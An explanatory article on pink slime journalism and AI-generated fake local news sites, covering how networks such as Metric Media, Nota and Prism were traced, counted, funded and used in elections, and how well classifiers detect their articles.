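# Pink slime journalism and AI-generated fake local news sites

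## What pink slime sites are and how they are counted

Pink slime journalism is the practice of running websites that pose as local news outlets but have no local newsroom. Some of these sites serve a party, a campaign or an interest group. Others exist to earn advertising money, and some are run by foreign influence operations. The practice developed in the United States, where companies began filling such sites with automatically generated stories in the 2010s. Language models now write many of the articles.

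A typical site looks like a small-town paper. Its name combines a place with an old newspaper word, as in the Hickory Sun or the Grand Canyon Times, and its stories cover house prices or the cheapest premium gasoline by zip code. Priyanjana Bengani, a researcher at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, described this mixture in *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019). *As local news recedes, the rising tide of ‘pink slime’*, from the Center for Health Journalism, also lists basketball scores, church schedules and recaps of school board meetings. Political stories appear among these items and often quote officials from only one party.

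Readers of these sites will not find a newsroom, and often won't find a named owner. Mexico Business Daily, one of the sites Bengani examined, gave no affiliation on its "About Us" or "Contact" pages. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* reports that the Alaska Navigator names its owner, the Republican-aligned group One Nation, only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site. The site also carries an article dated January 2026, although its domain dates only from March 2026.

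### From Journatic to Metric Media

The name comes from Ryan Smith, a journalist who worked for the content company Journatic. In 2012 he went public with its methods and compared its product to "pink slime," the cheap filler that processors add to ground beef. Journatic supplied newspapers with low-cost local stories, some of which had fake bylines, invented quotes or plagiarized text. Smith objected to how the company made its stories, but by the time of Columbia Journalism Review's *Investigating local partisan shadow news* (2020), the comparison was about the outlets' hidden agendas. Much of the later dispute over the label stems from that change.

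Journatic's founder, the conservative businessman Brian Timpone, renamed the company Locality Labs in 2013 and stayed in the business. Few people outside Illinois paid attention until October 20, 2019, when the Lansing State Journal reported that about three dozen unfamiliar local news sites had appeared in Michigan, all belonging to a company named Metric Media. The company planned a thousand sites, according to one site's "About" page, and Bengani wondered how many more already existed. Other newspapers soon brought the known total to around 200. In December 2019 Bengani published a count of at least 450 sites across 21 networks and five corporate entities.

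| Company | Sites, December 2019 | What the sites were | Known tie to Timpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric Media | 189 | Local sites in ten states, all new that year | Unclear; the sites used Locality Labs' privacy policy |
| Franklin Archer | 179 | Community sites, plus a "business daily" for every state and Washington, D.C. | Timpone's brother Michael was chief executive |
| Locality Labs | About 40 | Florida local sites, single-topic sites, foreign business dailies | Timpone's own company |
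| Local Government Information Services (LGIS) | 33 | Illinois local sites, eleven with print editions | Locality Labs prepared content for it |
| The Record | 11 | Legal news in eight states | Timpone was founding publisher |

The network then grew to about 1,250 sites by August 2020. Bengani had expected growth, but not on that scale, and noted that many of the new sites became active in January, before the pandemic. The network can grow this quickly because most of its stories are templated articles, which software produces by inserting figures from public data into fixed sentences.

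### How Bengani tied the sites together

Bengani started with one of the Michigan domains in the Lansing State Journal's story. Many of its articles came from another site, Michigan Business Daily, which had a sister site in every state. Bengani looked up one of these, Rhode Island Business Daily, in RiskIQ, a security tool that finds websites sharing a tracking identifier. Operators put these identifiers in their pages so that an outside service, such as Google Analytics, can report on traffic or performance. One identifier, from the monitoring service New Relic, appeared on 138 sites.

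The domain registration record for Blockshopper, one of the 138, led to Timpone, who had also registered several other sites on the list, including Chicago City Wire. Bengani next looked up all 138 domains in two databases that show which server hosts a domain and which other domains share that server's IP address. She ran every new domain through RiskIQ to look for more shared codes, then repeated the process. Finally, she manually compared bylines, page templates and privacy policies, and searched corporate and campaign finance records, to remove sites that had been included by accident.

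That manual work matters because a shared IP address is weak evidence that sites are connected. When Bengani looked up one website on Squarespace and one on Wix, two mass-market hosting companies, she found more than five million domains at each address. A shared analytics code is much stronger evidence because it lets the account holder see data on each site's audience, which competitors would be unlikely to share. Bengani found the same Google Analytics code on Franklin Archer's corporate website, LGIS's publications and several of the single-topic sites.

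Still, the technical traces are stronger evidence of common operation than of common ownership. Timpone told Bengani that Locality Labs sold its technology to newspaper companies and start-ups, and sites that shared only a supplier would show some of the same traces. Iowa's corporate registry lists Franklin Archer and Newsinator, a firm that Timpone incorporated in 2015, as alternative names of a single company. Bengani had no such record in 2019 for Metric Media, which Bradley Cameron founded. But Metric Media and Franklin Archer both advertised 3 million monthly page views and 600 stories a day, and neither explained its relationship to the other.

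The method can also miss sites. Franklin Archer's community sites, the largest network in the study, shared no server with any other network, so a search by IP address alone would not have found them.

### Three kinds of operator

The Timpone-linked companies are the best-documented example of a partisan network, meaning a group of sites under common control that serves a party, campaign or interest group. For years most such networks leaned Republican, but that has begun to change. Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* (2026) identified more than sixty sites that looked like Ohio local news and belonged to partisan networks of one side or the other. The publisher of one of them, TiffinOhio.net, used to work on Democratic campaigns, and its parent company's registered address is a Chicago apartment. Tow Center researchers could not verify the identities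 of the site's four staff reporters.

A commercial AI site has no evident political aim; its operator publishes articles written by a language model and hopes to earn money from advertising or search traffic. *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime* (Kennedy, 2026) reports what Maggie Scales, a reporter for the Lexington Observer in Massachusetts, found about a competitor, the Lexington-Concord Courier. The Courier belongs to Surround Sound Media, which runs 175 outlets nationwide with 12 employees. AI writes every article under the byline "Staff," and the site discloses this only on its "About" page.

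The third kind of operator is foreign. A foreign front is a fake outlet with a local-sounding name that serves another country's influence operation. NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) described 64 of them, including "The Boston Times" and "The Miami Chronicle," and traced them to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow.

Sorting a site into one of these groups requires knowing who runs it, which outsiders sometimes don't know. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on a set of lookalike sites of unknown origin aimed at key House races. Their content suggests a partisan purpose, but it is weak evidence of who owns them, since a foreign operation may also back a domestic candidate.

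### The dispute over the label

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses "pink slime" only for sites that hide a political motive or sponsor. This definition excludes commercial AI sites, however thoroughly they imitate newspapers, but it may include partisan outlets with real reporters, which has drawn objections.

Courier Newsroom, a progressive network that NewsGuard lists beside Metric Media, rejects the term "pink slime." Its editor in chief argued in 2020 that its outlets follow traditional journalistic standards and are openly progressive, and that lumping all partisan-leaning outlets together "creates false equivalency." Courier's founder, Tara McGowan, later complained that "old guard media elites" group it with "actual so-called pink-slime operations." *'Pink Slime'* (2024), Columbia Journalism Review's introduction to the Tow Center's collected research,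 quotes both.

The Tow Center accepts part of this. In an article on the rise of partisan local newsrooms, the Columbia Journalism Review distinguishes these newsrooms from pink slime networks. Pink slime networks rely on algorithmic stories, conceal their funding and are careless about bylines and mastheads. Partisan newsrooms typically have connections to the places they cover and produce solid journalism, some of it original reporting. By that description, Courier is not pink slime.

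The Center is less accepting of Courier's claim to openness. When Courier's editor called the network transparent, its owner was ACRONYM, a progressive political organization that the Center describes as dark money, meaning political spending whose original donors are undisclosed. Courier also changed its description of itself from "left-leaning" to "pro-Democracy" between late August and September 20, 2023. The Center says that which networks fit the definition is "arguably beside the point," because each new partisan entrant pulls local news further into a fight between parties. That may be a fair judgment about harm, but counting the sites requires a definition, and NewsGuard and the Tow Center use different ones.

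### News deserts

Writers usually attribute all three kinds of site to the decline of local newspapers, which has left news deserts, or communities with little or no local news coverage. The standard figures come from the Medill School of Journalism at Northwestern University, whose 2025 report on the state of local news found 213 US counties without any local news source and another 1,524 with only one. In these places, an unfamiliar site with a familiar place name faces little competition, and few residents are in a position to notice that something is wrong. Bengani has also pointed out that a surviving local paper, in Lansing, was the first to spot Metric Media.

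A lack of local news does not fully explain where the sites appear. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) pointed out that many of the partisan sites target swing states, which suggests that electoral value guides their placement at least as much as the lack of a newspaper. Adding a town costs very little when a model writes the copy, and commercial AI sites have started to enter towns that already have reporters. Lexington, for example, has a working local newsroom and four AI ventures, though Kennedy notes that three of the four do not claim to be news outlets.

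### NewsGuard's count of partisan sites

Most press coverage takes its totals from NewsGuard, which keeps two separate counts. One is of pink slime sites, which NewsGuard defines in political terms. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) counted 1,202 of them in November 2022, compared with 1,230 daily newspapers. The count was 1,197 on April 1, 2024, according to the Financial Times article *US local news swamped by 'pink slime' as political influence ramps up*. In June 2024, NewsGuard reported 1,265 sites and 1,213 dailies, and said that fake local news sites now outnumbered real ones.

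NewsGuard reached its June total by adding Dougan's 64 Russian fronts. Without them the count is 1,201, which is below the number of dailies and almost the same as in November 2022, so the domestic partisan networks had hardly grown overall in a year and a half. The number of sites is also weak evidence of how many operators there are, since the network Bengani traced alone had reached about 1,250 sites in 2020 and probably makes up most of NewsGuard's total.

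The count of 1,213 daily newspapers, which The Washington Times (2024) traced to a 2023 report from Northwestern University, was already a year old. The true number was probably lower by then, which helps NewsGuard's case. But the comparison leaves out weeklies, broadcasters and online-only newsrooms, which also report local news. NewsGuard's numbers therefore don't support its claim that a website purporting to cover local news is now more likely than not to be fake.

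The June 2024 total is also not a guide to the present, because partisan groups were still using the format two years later. Examples are the sixty-odd Ohio sites of 2026 and One Nation's network of at least six sites, which includes the Alaska Navigator.

### NewsGuard's count of AI content farms

The other count covers what NewsGuard calls AI content farms, sites that publish largely AI-generated news without clearly disclosing it. It began with 49 sites in May 2023 and had reached around 600 by that December, The Guardian Nigeria reported. NewsGuard (2026) announced a total of 3,006 in March 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and said the count was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. A later listing of NewsGuard's reports gives a total of 3,749.

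NewsGuard finds the sites with detection software from Pangram Labs, which estimates whether AI wrote a given text. When the software flags a substantial portion of a site's content, NewsGuard's analysts check the result and remove false positives. NewsGuard counts a site only if it also doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI and looks to an average reader like the work of human journalists.

Those are the three criteria in the March announcement. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the tracker page by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, was updated five days later with the same total, but it lists a fourth criterion: strong evidence, such as chatbot error messages left in articles, that the site publishes without significant human oversight. A site whose editors carefully revise undisclosed AI copy would meet the first three criteria but not the fourth.

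Few readers would mistake most of these sites for a local paper. They span 16 languages and tend to have generic names such as Times Business News. In October 2025, one of them, "News 24," ran a false report that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship, and advertisements from Expedia and AT&T appeared beside it. But the total also includes 358 sites that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Foreign fronts can therefore appear in both of NewsGuard's counts, and adding the two would count some sites twice. Neither count lists commercial AI sites that pose as local news separately, so the number of those sites is unknown.

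Both counts measure the number of sites, so a site with no visitors adds as much to the total as a popular one. Metric Media advertised 3 million monthly page views and said it funded more than 900 sites, an average of only roughly 3,300 monthly views per site.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It licenses its content farm list to advertisers, who use it to keep automatically placed ads off such sites, and outsiders must request the full list of domains. This makes the total hard to check, though not necessarily too high. The analysts review only sites that the software flagged, so they can remove errors but can't add sites it missed. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported a separate tally of more than 15,000 French AI news sites alone, about four times NewsGuard's figure for all 16 languages. Different definitions may explain part of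 that gap, but NewsGuard's figure looks more like a minimum than an estimate of the total.

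## How the articles are made, from templates to language models

A templated article starts as a row in a public data set. A writer composes a few sentences once, with gaps for the place name and the figures. Software fills the gaps from each row, chooses between words such as "up" and "down" by comparing two numbers, and posts the result on the site for that place.

Here is an invented example. A state publishes enrollment figures for its school districts, and the template reads:

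> [District] schools enrolled [number] students this fall, [up/down] [change] percent from [earlier number] a year ago.

Software can write local stories by filling a template with figures from a table, such as one of school enrollments. For the fictional district of Ashby Falls, it produces "Ashby Falls schools enrolled 2,140 students this fall, down 3.4 percent from 2,215 a year ago." For Port Denning, also fictional, the same template gives "Port Denning schools enrolled 3,318 students this fall, up 5.0 percent from 3,160 a year ago." If the state has 500 districts, one template yields 500 stories. All of them may be accurate, but the Ashby Falls story doesn't explain why the district lost 75 students, because the table doesn't include the reason and nobody called the district to ask.

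### What the content studies found

Asa Royal and Philip Napoli of Duke University measured how heavily Metric Media relied on this method. They collected the front pages of 999 of its sites every day from November 16, 2020, to February 1, 2021, and found about 217,000 unique articles. Software had generated about 97% of them. Clegg's summary of the study, *Fake news*, reports that nearly two-thirds of the sites published no human-written articles in that time. Statewide hubs made up only 5% of the network but supplied around 45% of the content on an average day. The few human writers were hardly local either, since the median author had stories in nine states.

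*NELA-PS* (Horne and Gruppi, 2024) tracked Metric Media and related networks from March 2021 to January 2024, checking the sites' news feeds twice a day and collecting 7.9 million articles from 1,093 sources. Metric Media produced 88% of the articles. The average article had 134 words, compared with 517 at 313 real local outlets. The pink slime sites also published nearly the same amount as one another, whereas output varies widely among real newsrooms. One would expect this uniformity if a central program, rather than the size of a local staff, determined how much each site publishes.

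The articles also repeat each other. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) filtered near-duplicates out of a random sample of 40,000 articles from this collection, which removed 76% of them. The same filter removed only 10% of the articles in a set of real local news.

Besides using templates, pink slime sites copied articles from other news outlets. Horne and Gruppi looked for closely matching texts in three periods of 2021 and 2022, and found that the sites had copied about 36,000 articles from real local outlets and another 12,000 from the Associated Press. This was a small share of the network's total output, but it means the sites were reusing other people's reporting before language models made that easy to disguise.

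### The dispute over political slant

Bengani concluded that the Metric Media sites were "designed to promote partisan talking points and collect user data." The Duke study supports the claim about partisan talking points. Of the stories that people wrote during the 78 days, 76% were about election fraud, at a time when Donald Trump was contesting the presidential result.

Chau Tong of the Missouri School of Journalism reached a different conclusion in an early analysis of 11 states. Tong's team found that conservative politicians received more coverage in conservative states and left-leaning politicians received more in liberal ones, so the overall split was roughly even. "There is no clear, systematic evidence of political bias," Tong said in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *The surprising truth about ‘pink slime’ journalism* (2025). National politicians appeared far more often than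 local ones, and politicians active on social media tended to get more attention.

Both findings could be right. Tong's result is an average over a very large body of mostly automated text, so a small number of targeted stories would barely affect it. In the Duke sample, human-written articles on election fraud made up only about 2% of the total. Stories can also serve a political purpose without favoring any politician by name. After the 2020 election, for instance, Metric Media published stories on absentee ballot rejection rates across its network. Timing may matter too. The size of Tong's dataset, nearly 8 million articles, suggests that the team used the NELA-PS collection, which begins a month after the Duke study ended.

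Tong's analysis is good evidence that the typical article is not propaganda, but much weaker evidence about what the networks publish when a particular election or a client's interests are at stake.

### Rewriting with a language model

With a language model, an operator no longer needs a data set. The model rewrites a story that another outlet has already reported. The operator then adds a byline and often an invented portrait, and publishes the article to attract visitors from search engines or social media. Journalists exposed three operations of this kind in 2026.

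The most detailed account of the rewriting concerns Nota, a company that sells AI tools to newsrooms. It launched 11 county news sites in September 2025, with two part-time editors. One of them, Jorge Rodríguez, told Poynter (2026) that he took articles from local outlets, ran them through Nota's tools and published the results under his own name. He used Google Translate for the Spanish versions. Poynter found more than 70 stories on the sites that contained uncredited work by at least 53 journalists from 29 outlets. One story, based on a Kansas City Star article, still said that "The Star" was not naming the students involved. Another reported the passage of a Utah day care bill two years late.

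The economics help explain the copying. Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, had said a story cost less than $10 to produce. Rodríguez was earning $30 an hour by the end, so he had less than 20 minutes to produce a story at that price. He said the goal was 10 to 15 stories a day. His former colleague Dulce Ramos, who relied on official websites and recordings of public meetings, produced 10 to 15 a week.

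Brandau blamed a "failure of contractor journalists to follow our editorial standards." He said the stories were supposed to draw on public information and that the sites were "live experiments" never meant for the public. But Nota had listed all 11 web addresses in a press release, and one site had a page asking readers for money. Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* reports that Brandau had earlier described every story as "fact-checked and written by our editorial staff." Rodríguez apologized to the journalists, but told Poynter that Nota had no written rules and emphasized quantity over quality. In a public statement, Rodriguez (2026) described the work as an exploration of AI tools, not traditional journalism. Nota took down the last site on March 31, 2026.

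Prism News went further and published articles that nobody had individually edited by hand, as its disclosure page acknowledged. The four-person Tel Aviv start-up launched in May 2026 and ran more than 200 sites, though some covered hobbies such as bonsai gardening rather than local news. Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) found that Prism had put Traverse City in the wrong part of Michigan and illustrated a flood story with a generated image of a raft rescue that never happened. Other generated images showed real people as a different race.

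The most serious error was that Prism's version of one of the station's stories named a teenager who had been attacked at a residential facility. The station had interviewed the teenager's parent but withheld the child's name. Maxwell Howard, the station's reporter, guessed that the system had identified the teenager from other public sources, such as local government records. Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026), part of a newsletter's investigation of the company, says that Prism removed the name after the station complained but would not explain how it got there.

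Daniel Koren, who handled Prism's partnerships, denied that the company copied articles. He told Spin Class that its system gathered facts from "multiple independent sources" and produced "a completely new article, written from scratch." He also pointed out that each invented reporter's name carried an "AI" mark linking to an explanation, and said the company corrected mistakes when it learned of them.

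Koren's account of the sourcing does not fit every case. Allan Leibowitz, who runs a specialist site about electronic drums, found that Prism had published counterparts to eight of the ten stories he ran over five weeks. Some of these contained his own interviews and test results, which probably had no independent source. In Spin Class' *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026), the media lawyer David Hoppe said Koren's explanation could be more damaging legally than an admission of copying, because it describes building a product on someone else's content and then competing with them for readers.

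Prism's sites went offline on August 13. Howard reported in *Prism News shuts down network* (2026) that a message on the company's website said it had "completed our initial experiment" and suspended all activity.

### Invented and borrowed bylines

The South Florida Standard had no real reporters. AI had created its editor-in-chief, "Sofia Delgado," including her portrait and a backstory about growing up in Hialeah. Much of the site's copy appeared to come from Florida Politics, a real news site. These details are from WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’ in South Florida* (2026), a story by Kate Payne of The Florida Trib.

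A journalism professor examined the site's code for Payne and linked the site to similar ones in Charleston and San Francisco, and to The Discoverability Company, a reputation management firm in Philadelphia. The firm's founder, Drew Chapin, helps people bury unwelcome search results under new material. At least nine of the "reporters" on the three sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud, so a search for one of those names might have turned up a journalist instead of the fraud case.

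The site's administrators told Payne that AI had generated the names at random, that any resemblance was coincidental, and that they had not intended to plagiarize. Chapin later accepted responsibility for the site, calling it a six-month "experiment" in search ranking, and declined to discuss clients. Coincidence is hard to believe because archived pages show that at some points in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco homepage had the name of someone convicted of fraud, including Chapin. The Standard went offline after Payne started asking questions.

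Other sites use the names of real journalists. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, found that the author pages of at least three former reporters on centraljersey.com carried stories they had not written and photographs of other people. Steven Bassin, who left almost four years ago, found his byline on a new article about Lionel Messi. The site once served several real newspapers, so its old author pages may make new articles seem more credible. Binswanger and Comber-Wilen suspect that AI is involved, but the false bylines alone do not prove it.

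British sites have got places wrong as well as people. London News North ran a story about a school in Enfield, Connecticut, becoming apartments for seniors, apparently mistaking the town for Enfield in London. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American*, passed on that finding from Press Gazette in November. Tobitt's *London news website publishes misleading ‘AI-generated fiction’* reports that an earlier site with a similar name, North London News, left the phrase "Inverted Pyramid Structure" in its subheadings. The Enfield Dispatch, one of the papers whose stories North London News reused, found that the site also added invented quotes and councillors.

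A misplaced story is not enough to identify a fake outlet, though. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Patch, an established local news company, uses AI to compile newsletters, and that readers regularly complain about stories from the wrong Springfield. Patch links to the outlets that did the reporting, while these sites generally did not.

### What changed and what did not

The largest change language models have brought is lower cost. Chapin showed a reporter that a $10 domain name and a short prompt were enough to produce a site with a masthead, fictional staff and a set of articles in 15 minutes. Templates already made each additional story cheap, but someone had to find a suitable data set and write the sentences, whereas a language model can work from any text.

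Language models can cover more topics than templates, which can report gasoline prices but not a zoning argument or a new bakery. Nota's sites ran a story about a bakery, but lifted nearly all of it from Dina Weinstein of the Henrico Citizen in Virginia, who had visited the shop, interviewed the staff in Spanish and tasted the cake. The prose is also more varied, so readers can no longer recognize the stories by their identical sentences.

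Language models also make errors that templates don't. A template can be wrong if its data are wrong, but a model can also make up a councillor or present an old event as news. In July 2026, Prism's site for McKinley County, New Mexico, published a story about a March 2020 robbery at a Walmart in Gallup. The article gave the date, but it still got about 250 shares and dozens of comments, most of them from people worried about security at the store.

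The articles still depend on someone else's work. Leibowitz observed that AI "can't discover something that isn't already on the web," and in these cases a local reporter had usually put it there. Indicator found that an AI podcast network using the same method released some episodes minutes after the articles they seemed to be based on.

Some AI outlets avoid copying other newsrooms. South Shore News, which covers 19 communities south of Boston, generates its stories from local government meetings. It still relies on public bodies for its material and leaves out whatever officials don't discuss in public. But South Shore News shows that AI outlets don't have to rewrite other newsrooms' stories, though doing so saves operators the time Ramos spent listening to meetings.

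### How the sites hope to earn money

Advertising is the most common way these sites plan to make money. Prism's launch material described automating production across hundreds of sites and earning ad revenue at scale. Prism had also raised venture capital, led by Flex Capital, which typically invests $500,000 to $2 million in companies at that stage. The South Florida Standard's administrators instead intended to raise the site's standing with search engines and then sell it to a domain investor.

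Prism's and Chapin's sites needed visitors but attracted few. Koren said that most of Prism's sites received very little traffic and that Google had not yet indexed many of them. Chapin reported 44,000 visitors across 17 sites with more than 3,500 pages, or about 13 visitors per page, and said search engines could tell his sites from established newspapers. Brandau said Nota's stories got "maybe three, six, nine views" each, but Nota's sites carried no ads and its main business was selling the software.

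Operators can avoid this problem by buying a site that already has an audience. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which buys legitimate news sites and fills them with AI-generated articles. The owners say the sites get 50 million page views a month. Reviving old titles predates the current language models. *Philadelphia Weekly lives on as a "zombie" site* (Axios, 2023) describes defunct newspapers whose new owners earned advertising money from nostalgia and search traffic.

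Other operators try to get their articles into Google Discover, the feed of suggested stories on Google's mobile app. Press Gazette reported in July 2025 that thousands of fake sites in France had been set up to exploit it, with an alleged 100 more in the UK.

Subscriptions are rarer. Kennedy reports in *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying to do* that South Shore News had 350 paying subscribers by June 2026. South Shore News is a small business, but it may be easier to sustain than Prism's because its readers pay for meeting coverage they might not find elsewhere. The site's founder also sits on the town of Whitman's governing board, which gives him a stake in local politics.

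### Detecting the articles

Automatic detection works fairly well on the older material. Shahriar and colleagues compared 9,473 pink slime articles from 2021 to 2023, after removing duplicates, with 10,000 articles from real local outlets. They found consistent differences in the writing:

| Feature | Pink slime | Real local news |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per article | 8.8 | 23.0 |
| Share of simple sentences | 60% | 44% |
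| Adjectives per 1,000 words | 75 | 65 |
| Vocabulary richness score | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The vocabulary score is the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words. It tends to rise with length in short texts, so pink slime articles probably score lower partly because they are shorter.

The researchers trained several classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples, to sort articles into the two groups. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged articles that are pink slime with the share of pink slime articles that the classifier catches. The best classifier using only hand-picked features, such as those in the table, scored 80%. BERT, a language model that they trained on the full text, scored 89%. To keep BERT from scoring well just by memorizing templates, they put each cluster of similar pink slime articles entirely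 in either the training set or the test set.

They then had eight language models rewrite the pink slime articles and ran the trained classifier again. Its score fell to between 61% and 69% for the open models, and to 48% and 50% for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The last two scores are roughly what random guessing would achieve, since the two kinds of article were about equally common. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were 2024 models that a small operator could easily afford.

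Retraining the classifier on rewritten articles brought the score back to 74–75%. Performance on the original articles fell by only 1% when the training data included some of them, and by 3% when it did not. Retraining therefore recovers more than half of the loss, but the classifier remains much less reliable than on unaltered templates, and operators can switch to a new language model at any time.

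The experiment may also understate how hard it is to catch a site like Prism. The models in the study rewrote templated stories, whereas Prism started with work by real reporters, which already has the length and variety that the classifier associates with genuine news. A positive result from software that detects AI writing, like the kind NewsGuard uses, doesn't distinguish a fake outlet from a newspaper that uses AI. Fake-news detectors don't help much either. Shahriar and colleagues tried three, and 60% of pink slime articles got past all three.

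In the 2026 cases, people noticed other signs. The publisher of the Henrico Citizen complained that Nota had stolen his paper's stories, and people traced the South Florida Standard to its operator through the site's code. Leibowitz learned about Prism when Koren emailed him a rewritten version of his own article and asked him to share it.

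## Who pays for the partisan sites and how they are used in elections

Partisan sites can survive without many readers because donors, campaigns and clients pay for them. The sites rarely disclose this funding. Researchers have pieced it together from the spending reports of political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money to influence elections, and from the tax returns of nonprofits, which become public a year or two later.

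### Metric Media's donors

The network's nonprofit arm, the Metric Media Foundation, reported revenue of $407,500 in 2019. Its largest donor that year was DonorsTrust, which passes on money from conservative donors without naming them. DonorsTrust gave $172,500 in 2019 and $1.27 million in 2020, both "for general operations," according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Metric Media network runs more than 1,200 local news sites* (2021). The 2020 grant made up nearly half of the foundation's revenue that year. DonorsTrust's chief executive, Lawson Bader, has said it makes about 4,000 grants a year and does not dictate how recipients spend them.

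The foundation pays most of its money to for-profit companies in the same network. In 2022 it took in $3.6 million and paid $3.4 million for "publishing and distributing" to Pipeline Media and Pipeline Advisors, where Timpone and Cameron are executives. DonorsTrust had stopped funding the foundation by then, and it is not clear who replaced it.

Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024) traced the money that four PACs and four nonprofits paid the network's companies in 2021 and 2022. Nearly $5 million of the $14 million came from the network's own foundation, and outside groups paid the remaining $9 million or so. Groups backed by the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein supplied about four-fifths of the outside money.

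Voters could not have known most of this at the time, because it emerged only in later filings. Shortly before the 2022 midterms, Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Pink slime’ network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs* (2022) could identify only $1.6 million, from three PACs.

### What the payers received

The largest outside payers bought much more than articles:

| Payer and main backer | Paid in 2021–22 | Purpose given in filings | Related work by the network |
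|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration of America (Uihlein) | $4.6 million | Research and consulting | Requested voter rolls for the group's VoteRef website |
| Restoration PAC (Uihlein) | $1.78 million | Production, media and management consulting | Supplied VoteRef's software and published stories about it |
| People Who Play by the Rules PAC (Uihlein) | $1.18 million | Website, text messages, consulting | Hosted sites attacking Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker; sent texts and robocalls in the Republican primary |
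| Saving Arizona PAC (Peter Thiel, technology investor) | About $240,000 | Mostly printing and postage | Carried the PAC's ads in a newspaper mailed to voters |
| Defend Texas Liberty PAC (Tim Dunn, oil and gas) | $57,075 | Advertising | Ran over 50 stories featuring Donald Huffines, a candidate for governor |

The filings rarely tie a payment to a particular service, so the last column is partly inference. VoteRef is the clearest case of the network reporting on a campaign that it was also helping to run. It publishes state voter rolls, including names and addresses, for people to search for fraud, and election officials have called its method flawed. Timpone co-founded it, according to a biography on another group's website. The network's sites ran hundreds of stories about VoteRef, and Columbia Journalism Review found none that mentioned Timpone's role.

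Some of the mailed newspapers identified their sponsors more openly than others. The Grand Canyon Times, mailed to Arizona homes in 2022, marked some pages as paid for by the Saving Arizona PAC. Illinois papers attacking Pritzker carried no such disclaimer, only a publisher's note promising "quality local content."

Clients could also order individual stories. Capitol Fax's *NYT takes deep dive into Timpone’s operation* (2020) quotes a New York Times investigation of the network's publishing tool, which listed more than 80 clients as "story watchers." Many pitched stories and told reporters what to write, whom to interview and what to ask. Clients ordered about 200 articles over 17 days in July 2020, a tiny share of the more than five million the network claimed to publish each month.

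Advocacy groups could also pitch stories to Metric Media's writers through Community Newsmaker, an online form the company launched in 2020. Several organizations were given their own pages on it, including Convention of States, which wants a constitutional convention to restrict federal power. Its parent group is a client of Cameron's consultancy. In spring 2020, the network ran over a hundred stories promoting Convention of States' campaign against pandemic lockdowns. Columbia Journalism Review's *Advocacy groups and Metric Media collaborate on local ‘community news’* (2021) found no disclosure of the relationship in any of them, but could not establish whether the form had led to any published story.

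Businesses also benefited. More than a hundred near-identical stories featured employees of Ashford Inc. or related companies. Ashford, a hotel investment adviser, was another of Cameron's clients. Some of the stories attributed the same quotation to different people. Ashford's chief executive, Monty Bennett, said most of the findings were wrong but gave no specifics.

More recently, the network has used its news sites to file public records requests. In February 2025, Metric Media sites asked four public universities in the Midwest for all employee emails from the previous year containing words such as "Indigenous" and "Diversity." Columbia Journalism Review (2026) described the requests as part of a joint effort with conservative activists that led to the firing of faculty and staff. According to Media Nation's *A pink-slime network is looking for ‘anti-American’ teaching materials*, Timpone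 defended similar requests in Massachusetts by citing "great public interest in what public universities are teaching students."

### The solar dispute in Knox County

In 2020 Metric Media agreed to buy the Mount Vernon News, the only newspaper in Knox County, Ohio, from the family that had owned it since 1939. It paid at least $1 million. The new owners cut the print schedule and told employees they would become contractors without benefits, and half of them quit immediately. By 2024 the paper had no local reporters.

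That year county residents were arguing over Frasier Solar, a plan to put solar panels on farmland the size of 630 football fields. The paper published at least 42 online stories about the project in 12 months, nearly all slanted against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fossil fuel interests are working to kill solar in one Ohio county*, a joint investigation with ProPublica and Floodlight, found that half the stories mentioned Knox Smart Development, which presented itself as a grassroots group. The group's founder testified at a state hearing that Tom Rastin was one of its larger donors. Rastin is a retired executive of Ariel Corporation, which makes gas compressors and is the county's largest employer. The paper's two stories on the hearing left out that testimony.

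The paper also ran a weekly column from the Empowerment Alliance, a gas advocacy group that Rastin leads. The Alliance reported spending at least $6.3 million on a public education campaign that included the column, but it is unclear whether the paper received any of that money. The evidence that coverage in Knox County was paid for is therefore circumstantial, though the coverage was plainly one-sided.

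The dispute also became an issue in the 2024 local primary. Before the vote, residents received a newspaper called the Ohio Energy Reporter, which reprinted the anti-solar stories and did not name its owner. The investigators traced it to the Metric Media network through its website code and mailing addresses. Thom Collier, a Republican county commissioner who thought landowners should decide for themselves, lost to an opponent of the project. The Mount Vernon News had repeatedly misused his remark about solar panels at the county jail to suggest he supported Frasier.

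Collier blamed "one or two people from Ariel" and their friends for the campaign. But many residents had their own objections, such as the loss of farmland, and the founder of Knox Smart Development denied that the oil and gas industry was involved. The state siting board later approved the project, and a group of property owners appealed in July 2025, Richland Source reported.

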